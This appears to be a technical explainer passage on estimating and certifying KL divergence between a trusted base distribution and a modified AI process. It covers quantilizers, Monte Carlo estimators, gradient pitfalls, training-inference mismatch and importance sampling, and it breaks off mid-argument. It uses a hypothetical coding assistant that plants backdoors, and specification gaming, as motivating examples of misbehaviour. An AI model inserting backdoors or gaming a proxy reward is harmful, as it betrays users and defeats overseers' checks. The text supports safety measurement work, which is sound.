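# Estimating and certifying divergence from a base distribution when output densities are intractable

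## What does it mean to measure distance from a base distribution?

Given a prompt, a generative AI system such as a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Together, the probabilities form a probability distribution. Developers often start from a distribution they have reason to trust, such as that of a model they have tested for months, and then change it. They may train the model further, have it write a hundred candidates and keep the best one, or put a planner on top of it. The outputs then follow a new distribution, and one can ask how far it is from the old one.

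Call the trusted reference the base distribution, P, and call the distribution of what the changed system actually outputs the process distribution, Q. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probabilities they give to an output x (for continuous outputs such as images, these are probability densities). The log density ratio, log q(x)/p(x), measures how much likelier x is under Q than under P. It is positive for outputs that the process favours more than the base does, and negative for outputs it favours less. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of this ratio over outputs drawn from Q:

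KL(Q||P) = Σ q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) ), summed over all outputs x.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Single terms of the sum can be negative. The total cannot, and it is zero only if Q and P are the same. Here is a case with three possible outputs:

| Output | Q | P | Log density ratio | Q × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
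| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.916 | −0.183 |

The last column adds up to 0.275 nats.

The order of the two distributions matters, although both orders give 0.275 in this example because P is Q in reverse. Suppose a coding assistant puts a backdoor into one program in a thousand under P and into half of all programs under Q. If we consider only whether a program has a backdoor, KL(Q||P) is 2.76 nats and KL(P||Q) is 0.69. Now suppose the process stops doing something that the base did half the time, and is otherwise unchanged. Then KL(Q||P) is 0.69 nats and KL(P||Q) is infinite. So KL(Q||P) is large when the process often does what the base rarely did, but modest when the process only stops doing something the base often did. That suits a safety limit, since any trust we have in P comes from observing what it does. The support of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives positive probability,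 and KL(Q||P) is infinite if the support of Q includes any output outside the support of P.

### Why anyone wants a limit

The usual reason to measure this distance is Goodhart's law, the observation that a metric stops being a good one once somebody makes it a target. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems should come with quantitative guarantees, which a checking component derives from a model of the world and a formal safety specification. They concede that the specification is a weak point. A proxy for "harm" may track human judgement well in ordinary situations but stop tracking it when a strong optimiser targets the proxy. They therefore require that a system be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that at some point there is nothing left to optimise. They set no limit on divergence from a base distribution.

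An earlier sketch of the same programme does include a distance. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple (2023) proposes that a plan should score lower the further world events depart from the status quo, meaning the course they would take if no powerful AI acted. Dalrymple notes that this could backfire, because a system penalised for departures could seize control of irrelevant things to hold them to their expected course. The proposed remedy is a world model so uncertain about human decisions that leaving people alone is the best way to keep the divergence small. The post does not define the divergence, and a commenter asked how anyone would implement it.

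Quantilizers limit divergence from a base distribution in a way simple enough to prove things about. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f. The base might be the actions a human would plausibly take. No action is more than 1/f times as likely as it is under the base. The expected value of any nonnegative cost is therefore at most 1/f times its value under the base, even if nobody thought to specify that cost. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that choosing from the top 10 percent has an expected cost at most ten times that of relying on the base itself. For the same fraction, KL(Q||P) is at most log 10, or 2.30 nats.

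The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution, and MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) adds that the guarantee disappears if the part of the designer's intent that the stated reward leaves out can raise the true score without limit. Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a deliberately faulty reward. They beat a pure optimiser in all three. In one task, the strictest quantilizer scored clearly higher than plain imitation of the human demonstrations, but in the other two, quantilizers scored somewhat lower than imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only for the pinball game, which was not where quantilizers did best.

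The most common use of this distance is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model to produce outputs that a learned reward model scores highly, and penalise it in proportion to its KL divergence from the original model. According to *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025), this penalty keeps the model from over-optimising the reward and keeps its text fluent.

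### How a language model draws an output

Most of the examples in this field are language models. A language model generates text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It computes a score for every token in the vocabulary from the prompt and the tokens so far, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities. A sampler draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special end marker. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logprob of the text (the logarithm of its probability) is therefore the sum of the logprobs of its tokens.

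Two settings, temperature and top-p, change the probabilities before the draw. The sampler divides the scores by the temperature. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likelier tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold, discards the others and rescales what remains. The "p" is this threshold, not the base distribution P. With a threshold of 0.8, the original three probabilities become 0.625, 0.375 and 0.

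These settings are part of the distribution, so one set of weights at two temperatures gives two distributions with a positive divergence between them. If P is the untruncated model above and Q is the truncated one, the divergence for that token is log(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats. If the roles are swapped, the divergence is infinite, because the process can now produce a token that the base cannot. A stated divergence means little unless the prompt, temperature and truncation are fixed for both distributions. For systems that answer many prompts, evaluators usually report an average over a collection of prompts, which can be small even when the divergence on one prompt is very large.

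The randomness comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a starting number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers that look random. The weights, prompt, settings and seed together determine the output, as long as the arithmetic runs identically each time. Q is therefore the distribution of outputs when the seed is chosen at random. A provider who tries fifty seeds and publishes their favourite result is sampling from a different distribution, even though the model could have produced the same text from a single randomly chosen seed.

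### Two facts about KL divergence

The first is the chain rule: the divergence of a sequence is the expected sum of its step divergences. For tokens,

KL(Q||P) = Σ E( KL( q(· | prefix) || p(· | prefix) ) ), summed over positions, with each prefix drawn from Q.

It holds because the probability of a sequence is a product of conditional probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is a sum. The expectation weights each conditional divergence by the probability of the tokens before it. Suppose Q and P have the same distribution over the first token, and the same distribution over everything after it unless that token is a rare one with probability 0.1, in which case they diverge by 3 nats. The divergence of the whole sequence is then 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 nats.

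The rule is useful because the divergence at a single step is a sum over a finite vocabulary, which a computer can calculate exactly. Summing over all possible strings is infeasible in general, as Amini and colleagues point out, because there are infinitely many. The rule also means that small differences add up. An average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 20 nats over 2,000 tokens. A limit that does not state whether it applies per token or per output is therefore ambiguous by a factor equal to the number of tokens in the output.

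The other fact, the data-processing inequality, is that applying the same function to outputs from Q and from P cannot increase the divergence, because a function can merge different outputs but cannot separate identical ones. In the three-output example, a function that treats A and B as the same leaves Q = (0.8, 0.2) and P = (0.5, 0.5), and the divergence drops from 0.275 to 0.193 nats. A function that merges A and C leaves 0.7 and 0.3 in both distributions, and the divergence drops to zero. Comparing summaries of outputs, such as topics or a classifier's verdicts, therefore gives a figure no higher than the true divergence. Such a comparison can show that a process has moved too far, but not that it stayed close.

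The inequality also turns a limit on divergence into a limit on the probability of a bad event, if the function reports only whether the event occurred. Suppose an event has probability 0.001 under P. If every output can become at most ten times likelier, as with the quantilizer above, the event has probability at most 0.01 under Q. If we know only that KL(Q||P) stays below the same 2.30 nats, the probability can reach 0.43. KL is an average, so a few outputs can have very large ratios if the ratios elsewhere are low. A KL limit therefore protects much less against rare disasters than a cap on every ratio does.

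### What the measurer has access to

Divergence is easiest to estimate when any output can be scored under both distributions. Someone who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can run both versions on the same text and subtract the logprobs. Amini and colleagues did this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and a version of it tuned to write positive film reviews. They still couldn't compute the exact divergence, but they could compute the log density ratio of each sampled text and average these ratios to estimate it.

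Often only samples from a distribution are available, not its density. For example, a planner might draft an answer, criticise the draft and rewrite it several times. Many different drafts can end in the same final text x, so its probability q(x) is a sum over all of them. The density is called intractable because this sum exists but nobody can compute it. The base distribution can have an intractable density too. In Carey's experiments the base was human play: 901 runs of one control task, 3,835 of another and 380 games of pinball. Human play has no density that anyone can look up, and Carey counts this among the errors that may undermine the theoretical guarantee.

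A third case, between scoring and sampling, is when only bounds on the densities are available. For some image generators, for instance, log p(x) takes too much computation to evaluate exactly, but a lower bound can be computed. An upper bound on the log density ratio log(q(x)/p(x)) requires an upper bound on q(x) and a lower bound on p(x), so lower bounds on both are not enough.

Finally, we may know the selection procedure without knowing the densities. For example, if we can confirm that a quantilizer picks at random from the top tenth of the base distribution, we know that no action is more than ten times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base. This bound doesn't require computing any action's probability, but it relies on the description of the procedure being accurate.

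We may have different kinds of access to the two distributions. Often we can compute the probability that the base model assigns to an output, but can only draw samples from a search process built on top of it.

### Estimates and certificates

An estimate is expected to lie near the true divergence, with no guarantee for a single run. A certificate is an upper bound on the divergence that holds with a stated probability or by proof. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar distinction for probabilities of failure. They rank methods of checking from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, methods that converge only if they run forever at level 6, and sound bounds, which the true probability cannot exceed, at level 9. For strong guarantees they accept level 8 or higher. The British research agency ARIA, which funds work in this area, is also interested in upper bounds. In *Safeguarded AI*,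 Ammann (2026) gives an example of a specification that limits the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, with a certificate as the evidence that a system meets it.

An upper bound is needed because passing a process that has broken the limit is much worse than failing a harmless one, and sampling can easily produce an estimate that is too low. Suppose one output in a thousand under Q is a long text with a log density ratio of 1,000 nats. These texts alone add one nat to the divergence. A sample of 100 outputs will contain none of them about 90 percent of the time, and the estimate will then be too low by roughly one nat, with nothing in the sample to indicate the error.

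Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, certify a limit on how often a controller, such as a robot's, breaks a safety rule. They first run a base controller N times. If no run breaks the rule, the natural estimate of the violation rate is zero, and the certified upper bound is the ε for which (1 − ε)^N equals the tolerated chance of error. For 1,000 clean runs and a 5 percent chance of error, that bound is about 0.3 percent. They then train a new controller under the hard constraint that no action, in any situation, may be more than α times as likely as under the base controller. These ratios multiply over an episode of T steps, so the new violation rate is at most ε·α^T in any environment, provided it is the same for both controllers.

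The bound is valid but loosens quickly as the number of steps grows. With α at 1.1, 0.3 percent becomes 0.8 percent after ten steps and 35 percent after fifty. Just past sixty steps, it exceeds 100 percent and no longer rules anything out. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the bound for short episodes.

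## How is the divergence estimated when both distributions can score an output?

If we can draw outputs from Q and compute both q(x) and p(x) for each, we can make a Monte Carlo estimate of the divergence by computing a number from each output and taking the mean. The obvious number is the log density ratio, but other choices can need far fewer samples.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three choices, which are now common in reinforcement learning for language models. Write r = p(x)/q(x), so that the log density ratio is −log r. The three are:

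k1 = −log r
k2 = ½(log r)²
k3 = r − 1 − log r

The bias of an estimator is the difference between its mean and the true divergence, and averaging more samples does not remove it. The variance measures how much single-sample estimates scatter around their mean, and averaging n independent samples divides this variance by n.

### k1, k2 and k3

k1 is the log density ratio itself, so its mean is the divergence by definition. Because it is negative for some outputs, an average of a few samples can be negative too, although the divergence cannot. Much of its variance comes from these changes of sign.

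k2 is never negative, because it ignores which distribution favours the output and keeps only the size of the disagreement. Its mean is half the variance of the log ratio plus half the squared divergence, which is generally not the divergence. The bias is small when Q and P are close. To see why, write u = log r. The mean of r under Q is Σ q(x)·p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1, so the mean of e^u is 1. Expanding e^u as a power series and rearranging gives

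KL(Q||P) = E(u²)/2 + E(u³)/6 + …

The leading term is the mean of k2, and the terms it leaves out shrink faster than the divergence as Q approaches P.

k3 comes from a standard technique, the control variate: add a quantity whose mean is known to be zero and which tends to be low when the estimate is high. Since r has mean 1, r − 1 qualifies, and k1 + λ(r − 1) is unbiased for any λ. The best λ depends on quantities nobody knows in advance. Schulman sets it to 1, which has the convenience that k3 is never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

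Here are the estimators on the three-output example, where Q is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), P is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and the divergence is 0.275 nats:

| | A | B | C | Mean under Q | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.630 |
| k1 | 0.916 | 0 | −0.916 | 0.275 | 0.512 |
| k2 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.294 | 0.037 |
| k3 | 0.316 | 0 | 0.584 | 0.275 | 0.043 |

A standard error of 0.01 nats would require about 5,100 samples with k1 and about 430 with k3. k2 has the lowest variance but is biased upward by 0.019 nats. Amini and colleagues prove that the covariance of k1 and r − 1 is −(KL(Q||P) + KL(P||Q)), so the best λ is the sum of the two divergences divided by the variance of r. Here that is 0.550/0.630, or 0.87, which would lower the variance further, to 0.032.

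Schulman tests the estimators on normal distributions with unit variance. When the means are 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of a single k1 value is then 20 times the true divergence, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 is only 0.2 percent. When the means are 1 apart, the divergence is 0.5 nats, and k2 and k3 lose most of their advantage. The standard deviation is 2 times the divergence for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, while k2 is 25 percent too high on average. Schulman concludes that k3 looks strictly better than k2. Although k3 works well in these examples, it can fail badly in others.

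### When k3 fails

The variance of k3 depends on the mean of r², which is Σ p(x)²/q(x). This sum is large if the process rarely does something the base does often. Suppose the base refuses a request half the time and the process refuses it once in a million. If we look only at whether an output is a refusal, the divergence is 0.693 nats. k1 is almost exactly 0.693 on every sample except refusals. k3 is 0.193 on those same samples and about 500,000 on a refusal. Its mean is correct, but 99 percent of samples of 10,000 outputs contain no refusal, and in those the estimate is half a nat too low with no visible scatter.

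The variance can be infinite even when the divergence is small. Suppose two models differ only in their probability of ending the text after each token, which is 0.1 for the base and 0.2 for the process. The divergence is 0.222 nats. For a text of L tokens, r is 0.5 × 1.125^(L−1), which grows exponentially with length, while the probability of that length under Q is multiplied by 0.8 for each extra token. Each extra token therefore multiplies the term in the mean of r² by 0.8 × 1.125² = 1.0125, and the sum diverges. k1 changes only linearly with length, and its variance is 0.28.

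*Ordered Policy Optimization* (2026) states the condition using a tail index, which is larger for heavier tails. The ratio has finite variance if its tail index is below 1/2. In the stopping example, the index is 0.53.

k3 also loses its unbiasedness if P can produce outputs that Q cannot, because then the mean of r is below 1. Top-p truncation has exactly this effect. In the first section's example, truncation changed the token probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.625, 0.375, 0), a divergence of 0.223 nats. Here r is 0.8 for both remaining tokens, so k3 is 0.023 on every sample. It has no variance at all, and it is a tenth of the right answer. k1 gives 0.223.

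Training libraries commonly compute k3 for each token and sum the results, rather than computing it once from the probability of the whole text. This fixes the problem in the stopping example, where the ratio at a single position can only be 0.5 or 1.125. It does not help with truncation, or with a token that the base often chooses and the process almost never chooses.

### Averaging over the next token exactly

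For language models, using the full next-token distributions can also lower the variance. The log ratio of a text is a sum of token log ratios, each of which depends on the token that was sampled. But the model has already computed the probability of every possible token at each position, so Amini and colleagues use the sampled text only for its prefixes. At each prefix, they replace the sampled token's log ratio with the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions, then add up these divergences. This kind of replacement is called Rao–Blackwellization.

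The result is unbiased by the chain rule, and it is never negative, because every term is a divergence. At a single position its variance cannot be higher than that of k1. Let X be the sampled token's log ratio and D the exact next-token divergence, which is the mean of X given the prefix. The law of total variance gives

Var(X) = Var(D) + E( Var(X | prefix) ),

and the last term cannot be negative.

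The same inequality does not hold in general for whole texts, although Amini and colleagues state it as a theorem. Suppose P gives probability 1/4 to each of the two-token texts 00, 01, 10 and 11, and Q is P with 11 filtered out. Every output of Q then has the log ratio log(4/3), or 0.288 nats, so k1 is exact from a single sample. The Rao–Blackwellized estimate is 0.057 for the texts that start with 0 and 0.750 for the text that starts with 1. Its mean is correct, but its variance is 0.107, while the variance of k1 is zero. In k1, a low log ratio on the first token offsets a high one on the second, and averaging over each token separately removes the offset. The error in the published proof is to treat the variance of a sum along one text as equal to the variance of a sum whose terms come from independent texts.

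The method still helps whenever such offsets are weak. When they might be strong, one can use the difference between k1 and the Rao–Blackwellized estimate as a control variate, since its mean is zero. With the best weight, the combined estimate has a variance no higher than that of either estimate alone.

In practice Amini and colleagues found a clear gain. They took the GPT-2 model tuned for positive film reviews, chose 512 prompts of two to eight tokens, drew 4,000 texts for each and compared the estimators over repeated small samples:

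| Estimator | Average estimate (nats) | Standard deviation, 1 sample per prompt | Standard deviation, 10 samples per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Rao–Blackwellized | 6.76 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| k1 + λ(r − 1), λ fitted | 6.76 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| k3, on whole texts | 6.28 | 2.54 | 0.79 |

A fall from 0.16 to 0.11 means that k1 needs about twice as many samples for the same precision. k3 was worst on neutral and negative prompts, where the original model often wrote negative reviews and the tuned model hardly ever did, so r was occasionally very large. Fitting λ removed the instability but did not improve on k1, as expected, because the best λ approaches zero as the variance of r grows. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average of 6.28 to numerical instability. Missing rare outputs would also lower the average.

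The exact next-token sums add little computation, because the model must score the whole vocabulary anyway to sample. Memory is a bigger problem. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, put current vocabularies at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, and a training system would have to store that many numbers per position for each of the two models. As a compromise, they propose summing exactly over the k most likely tokens, then drawing one of the remaining tokens and weighting its log ratio by their total probability. This estimate is unbiased for any k. In the three-output example with k = 1, the exact part is 0.458, for output A. The extra draw adds 0 if it is B and −0.458 if it is C, so the estimate is 0.458 or 0, with a mean of 0.275 and a variance of 0.050.

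### Estimating the value and estimating the gradient

Training a model to stay near its base requires the gradient of the divergence, which is how the divergence changes with each of the model's parameters. A good estimator of the divergence's value can still give bad gradients. Changing the parameters changes both the log ratio of each output and which outputs the model produces. Software that differentiates a sample average accounts only for the first effect, because it treats the sampled outputs as fixed.

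Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive the gradient that each estimator gives when differentiated. Differentiating k1 gives zero on average, because Σ q ∇log q = ∇ Σ q and the probabilities always sum to 1. Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, that of KL(Q||P), even though its value is biased. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of KL(P||Q), the divergence in the other direction. Suppose a softmax over three scores produces Q in the three-output example. The derivatives of KL(Q||P) with respect to the scores of A, B and C are 0.321, −0.082 and −0.238. On average, differentiating k2 gives these values, while k1 gives zero for all three and k3 gives 0.3, 0 and −0.3.

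Zhang and Ba construct estimators with the right value and gradient for a single token, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. These approaches are still incomplete for whole texts because early tokens influence how far the models diverge later. Tang and Munos show that a penalty differentiated token by token misses this influence.

There are two places to put the penalty. A developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, so that training makes high-divergence outputs less likely, or add it to the loss and let the software differentiate it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems, with four configurations and several penalty strengths:

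| Configuration | Gradient of KL(Q||P) for whole texts | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at some strengths |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

People who use GRPO, a popular training algorithm, usually put k3 in the loss, but putting k1 in the reward worked better. At the weakest penalty, the Qwen model scored on average 6 percent higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19 percent higher on science questions outside the training domain. Llama's gains were 16 and 4 percent. When Shah and colleagues trained on outputs from older versions of the model, as large systems often do to save time, all four gradients were biased, but the same two configurations stayed stable.

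For long reasoning and agents, Zhang and Ba instead recommend putting a token-by-token penalty in the loss. On question answering with a search engine, a method that penalised the divergence of whole texts reached 10.6 percent accuracy, compared with 31.2 percent for ordinary GRPO and 34.8 percent for GRPO with their moving reference model. That reference is a running average of the model's recent weights, so staying close to it does not limit the distance from the original base.

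Both comparisons are based mainly on task accuracy, which does not measure how close a model stays to its base. In a further test by Shah and colleagues, on code reasoning, using no penalty gave the best result. Amini and colleagues examined the trade-off between reward and divergence directly. They trained 18 models with gradients based on k1 and 18 with Rao–Blackwellized gradients, then selected the models that no other model beat on both measures. The Rao–Blackwellized group accounted for 76 percent of the selected models, and for 95 percent of those with a divergence below 5 nats.

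### When the sampler and the scorer disagree

All these estimators assume that the system drew x with probability q(x). PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, which documents one implementation of k3, warns that on tokens from any other source the result is still nonnegative but estimates neither KL divergence. Large training systems routinely violate this assumption. They generate text with a fast serving engine, then recompute the logprobs with a separate training engine. Even with identical weights, the two engines produce slightly different probabilities because they carry out the arithmetic differently.

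Call the serving engine's distribution Q_s and the training engine's Q_t. If we sample from Q_s but score with Q_t, the mean of k1 is

E( log q_t(x)/p(x) ) = KL(Q_s||P) − KL(Q_s||Q_t).

The estimate is too low by the divergence between the engines. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a divergence of 0.0008 nats per token for an unmodified copy of vLLM, a common serving engine. Over 2,000 tokens, that adds up to 1.6 nats. Storing the weights or intermediate results in fewer bits increases the divergence, as does generating text with weights that are a few updates old.

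Training can succeed even when the mismatch is too large to ignore. Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on its own outputs to match a teacher model, and quality held up at more than 200 times the ordinary mismatch. At that level, an estimate for a 2,000-token text would be off by over 300 nats.

A mismatch between training and serving probabilities can also go undetected by the usual monitors. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a serving engine that reproduces the training engine's probabilities exactly, which isolates the mismatch's effect. With vLLM, the average difference per token was small, but a few tokens differed by about 1 nat. In one experiment, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while with the exact engine it stayed near 0.93. During the decline, k1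 and k3 estimates of the divergence between successive versions of the model hardly changed when they used the training engine's probabilities. Positive and negative errors cancelled in k1. Both estimates rose noticeably when the calculation used the serving engine's recorded probabilities.

To measure what users receive, the remedy is therefore to record q(x) in the serving engine as it samples. If P means the base model as served, its logprobs should come from the same engine. Reweighting the samples afterwards is a weaker fix. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual token-by-token correction adjusts the next-token probabilities at each prefix, but not how often the system reaches that prefix. Yu and colleagues added noise to the serving engine's weights and compared a noise level that training tolerated with one that it did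 not. The error from altered prefixes was 5.3 times as large at the second level, while the error at individual tokens was only 2.1 times as large.

Measuring the gap between two engines takes little compute. Yu and colleagues generate a small set of texts with the engine being tested, score the same tokens with a standard engine and average the log probability ratios, which is k1 applied to two engines. They checked six configurations in 24 minutes on one graphics processor. According to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), the training library verl logs the same average at every step, along with the variance of the probability ratio between the engines. Tracking the variance is useful because a few badly mismatched tokens can raise it sharply while barely changing the average.

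## How many samples does a guarantee on the divergence need?

The number of samples needed for a certificate depends on which distribution we can sample, which we can score, and what we know in advance about the log density ratio. If all our samples come from P, the number needed grows exponentially with the divergence. If we can sample from Q and score outputs under both distributions, a few thousand samples can give a useful lower bound. But no number of samples gives an upper bound unless we assume something about the outputs we haven't seen.

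### Reweighting samples from the base

A developer may have a large log of outputs from an old model and want to know how often a new model would do something harmful before deploying it. If both models can score the logged outputs, the developer can weight each output x by the density ratio ρ(x) = q(x)/p(x) and take an average. This is importance sampling. For a quantity f and n draws from P, the estimate is

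I_n(f) = (1/n) Σ f(x_i) ρ(x_i).

Its mean is correct for any n, as long as P can produce everything that Q can. But a single estimate is usually far off until n reaches roughly exp(KL(Q||P)), as Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove. Write L for KL(Q||P), Y for an output drawn from Q, I(f) for the true average of f under Q, and ‖f‖ for the root mean square of f under Q. If n = exp(L + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

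E|I_n(f) − I(f)| ≤ ‖f‖ ( e^(−t/4) + 2 √Pr( log ρ(Y) > L + t/2 ) ).

If instead n = exp(L − t), then for the constant function 1 and any δ between 0 and 1,

Pr( I_n(1) ≥ 1 − δ ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + Pr( log ρ(Y) ≤ L − t/2 ) / (1 − δ).

The constant function 1 is a useful test because its true average is always 1. An estimate well below 1 means the sample has missed much of Q.

A typical output of Q has a log ratio near L, so it is about e^L times rarer under P. Intuitively, we need about e^L draws from P before such outputs appear in the right proportion. In a much smaller sample, nearly all outputs are ones Q rarely produces, and their total weight is too small.

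Both bounds include a probability that the log ratio is far from its mean. They are useful only when t is large compared with this spread, which can be considerable. If the log ratio is normally distributed under Q with standard deviation s, the mean of p/q under Q is exp(−L + s²/2). That mean has to be 1, so s = √(2L). The last column of this table gives the n that exceeds the density ratio of 95 percent of Q's outputs in the normal case:

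| Divergence (nats) | e^L | Standard deviation of log ratio | n above 95% of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 × 10^4 | 4.5 | 3.5 × 10^7 |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 6.3 | 1.6 × 10^13 |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 7.7 | 3.7 × 10^18 |

The last column matters because of a sharper result by Beh, Flayac and colleagues (November 2026) in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. They consider a sequence of problems in which the distributions and n may all change, and prove that the total weight I_n(1) converges to 1 if and only if ρ(Y)/n converges to zero in probability. So n has to grow faster than the density ratio of nearly every output of Q.

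One direction has a short proof. Let A be the set of outputs where the ratio q/p exceeds n. Since p is less than q/n on A, P(A) is less than Q(A)/n, so the chance that n draws from P include anything in A is less than Q(A). If Q(A) is one half, a set of n draws misses A at least half the time.

The two conditions can be far apart, as they are for the first section's coding assistant, which puts backdoors into half of its programs instead of one in a thousand. The divergence L is 2.76 nats, so e^L is only 16, but 98 percent of samples of 16 programs from P contain no backdoor. The ratio for a backdoored program is 500, and n has to be well above that. The theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis still holds, but it is uninformative here because the standard deviation of the log ratio, 3.5 nats, is larger than its mean. Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2022), in *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case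 optimal importance proposals*, likewise consider the exponential rule rigorous for large divergences under uniform tail conditions, but quite inaccurate as a guide to practical sample sizes.

### Effective sample size as a warning sign

In practice nobody knows L beforehand, so people look at the weights for signs of trouble. The most common summary is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ ρ_i)² / Σ ρ_i².

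The effective sample size equals n if all weights are the same and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. Three draws with weights 8, 1 and 1 have an effective sample size of about 1.5. It is meant to be the number of direct draws from Q that would give the same precision, but according to *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021), that number is intractable and the formula only approximates it. In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) retrace the derivation and conclude that it requires so many assumptions that the formula is hard to defend even as a reasonable approximation.

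A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but, as *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) points out, a high one shows only that the weights are not strongly concentrated. In the backdoor example, 16 programs without a backdoor all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 16, the maximum, even though the sample missed half of Q.

The estimated variance of I_n(f) has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size by which this estimate will probably fall below the tolerance, however far apart Q and P are. Their bound on that sample size is astronomically large (about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1), so the theorem is mainly of conceptual interest. But they also show the failure in a small example, where P is the distribution of the number of heads in 100 fair coin tosses, Q is the same for a coin that lands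 heads 70 percent of the time, and the divergence is 8.2 nats. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even where the actual error was large.

They suggest instead averaging the largest weight's share of the total over repeated samples, and accepting n once this average falls below a threshold such as 1 percent. This test correctly flagged the small samples in the coin example, but they acknowledge that it can also fail. Suppose the base puts a backdoor into one program in a million rather than one in a thousand. With 1,000 draws, the average largest share is about 0.2 percent, which passes, even though 99.9 percent of such samples contain no backdoor.

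*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) proposes a version of the effective sample size based on KL divergence, which is n divided by the exponential of the divergence of the normalised weights from equal weights. This divergence is at most log n, reached when one draw has all the weight. A reweighted sample of n draws therefore can't represent a distribution much more than log n nats from the one that produced it, so the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the divergence.

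### The two tails of the log ratio

If we can sample from Q and score the outputs under both distributions, we can average k1 without reweighting. The difficulty now is that the log ratio can have a heavy upper tail.

Its lower tail is always thin. For any t > 0,

Q( log q(x)/p(x) ≤ −t ) ≤ e^(−t).

To see this, let B be the set of outputs with a log ratio of at most −t. On B, q is at most e^(−t) p, so Q(B) ≤ e^(−t) P(B) ≤ e^(−t). For t = 10, this means that fewer than one output in 22,000 can have a log ratio below −10. Beh and colleagues use the closely related fact that if we set all positive log ratios to zero, the average log ratio is at least −1.

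The upper tail has no comparable limit. Even if we knew the divergence, Markov's inequality would guarantee only that the share of outputs with a log ratio above u is at most (KL(Q||P) + 1)/u. With a divergence of 1 nat, this bound allows up to one output in 500 to have a log ratio above 1,000.

So a sample is much more likely to miss the outputs that raise the average than to overrepresent them. In the first section's example of rare texts with a log ratio of 1,000 nats, most samples of 100 outputs contain none of these texts, and the rest give estimates at least 9 nats too high. The estimator is unbiased, but a single run will probably give an estimate that is too low.

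Because the lower tail is thin, we can certify a lower bound on the divergence without any assumption about Q or P. Before sampling, we choose a cap, say 20 nats. We then replace every log ratio above 20 with 20 and every one below −10 with −10. The cap can only lower the mean. The floor can raise it, but by at most e^(−10), or about 0.00005 nats, because of the tail bound above. The clipped log ratios lie in a range of 30 nats, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average is likely to stray from its mean. With 10,000 samples and 99 percent confidence, the true divergence is at least the average of the clipped log ratios minus 0.46 nats.

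An evaluator can therefore prove that a process has exceeded a limit of, say, 5 nats if the clipped average is high enough. Many other properties of an unknown distribution also allow guarantees in only one direction. For example, data can support the claim that a density has at least three peaks, but generally not the claim that it has at most three (Donoho, 1988, *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*).

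### Why an upper bound needs assumptions

No method that works for every process can take n outputs, together with their probabilities under Q and P, and return a finite number that is at least KL(Q||P) with 99 percent probability. We can show this by constructing two processes that such a method can't distinguish.

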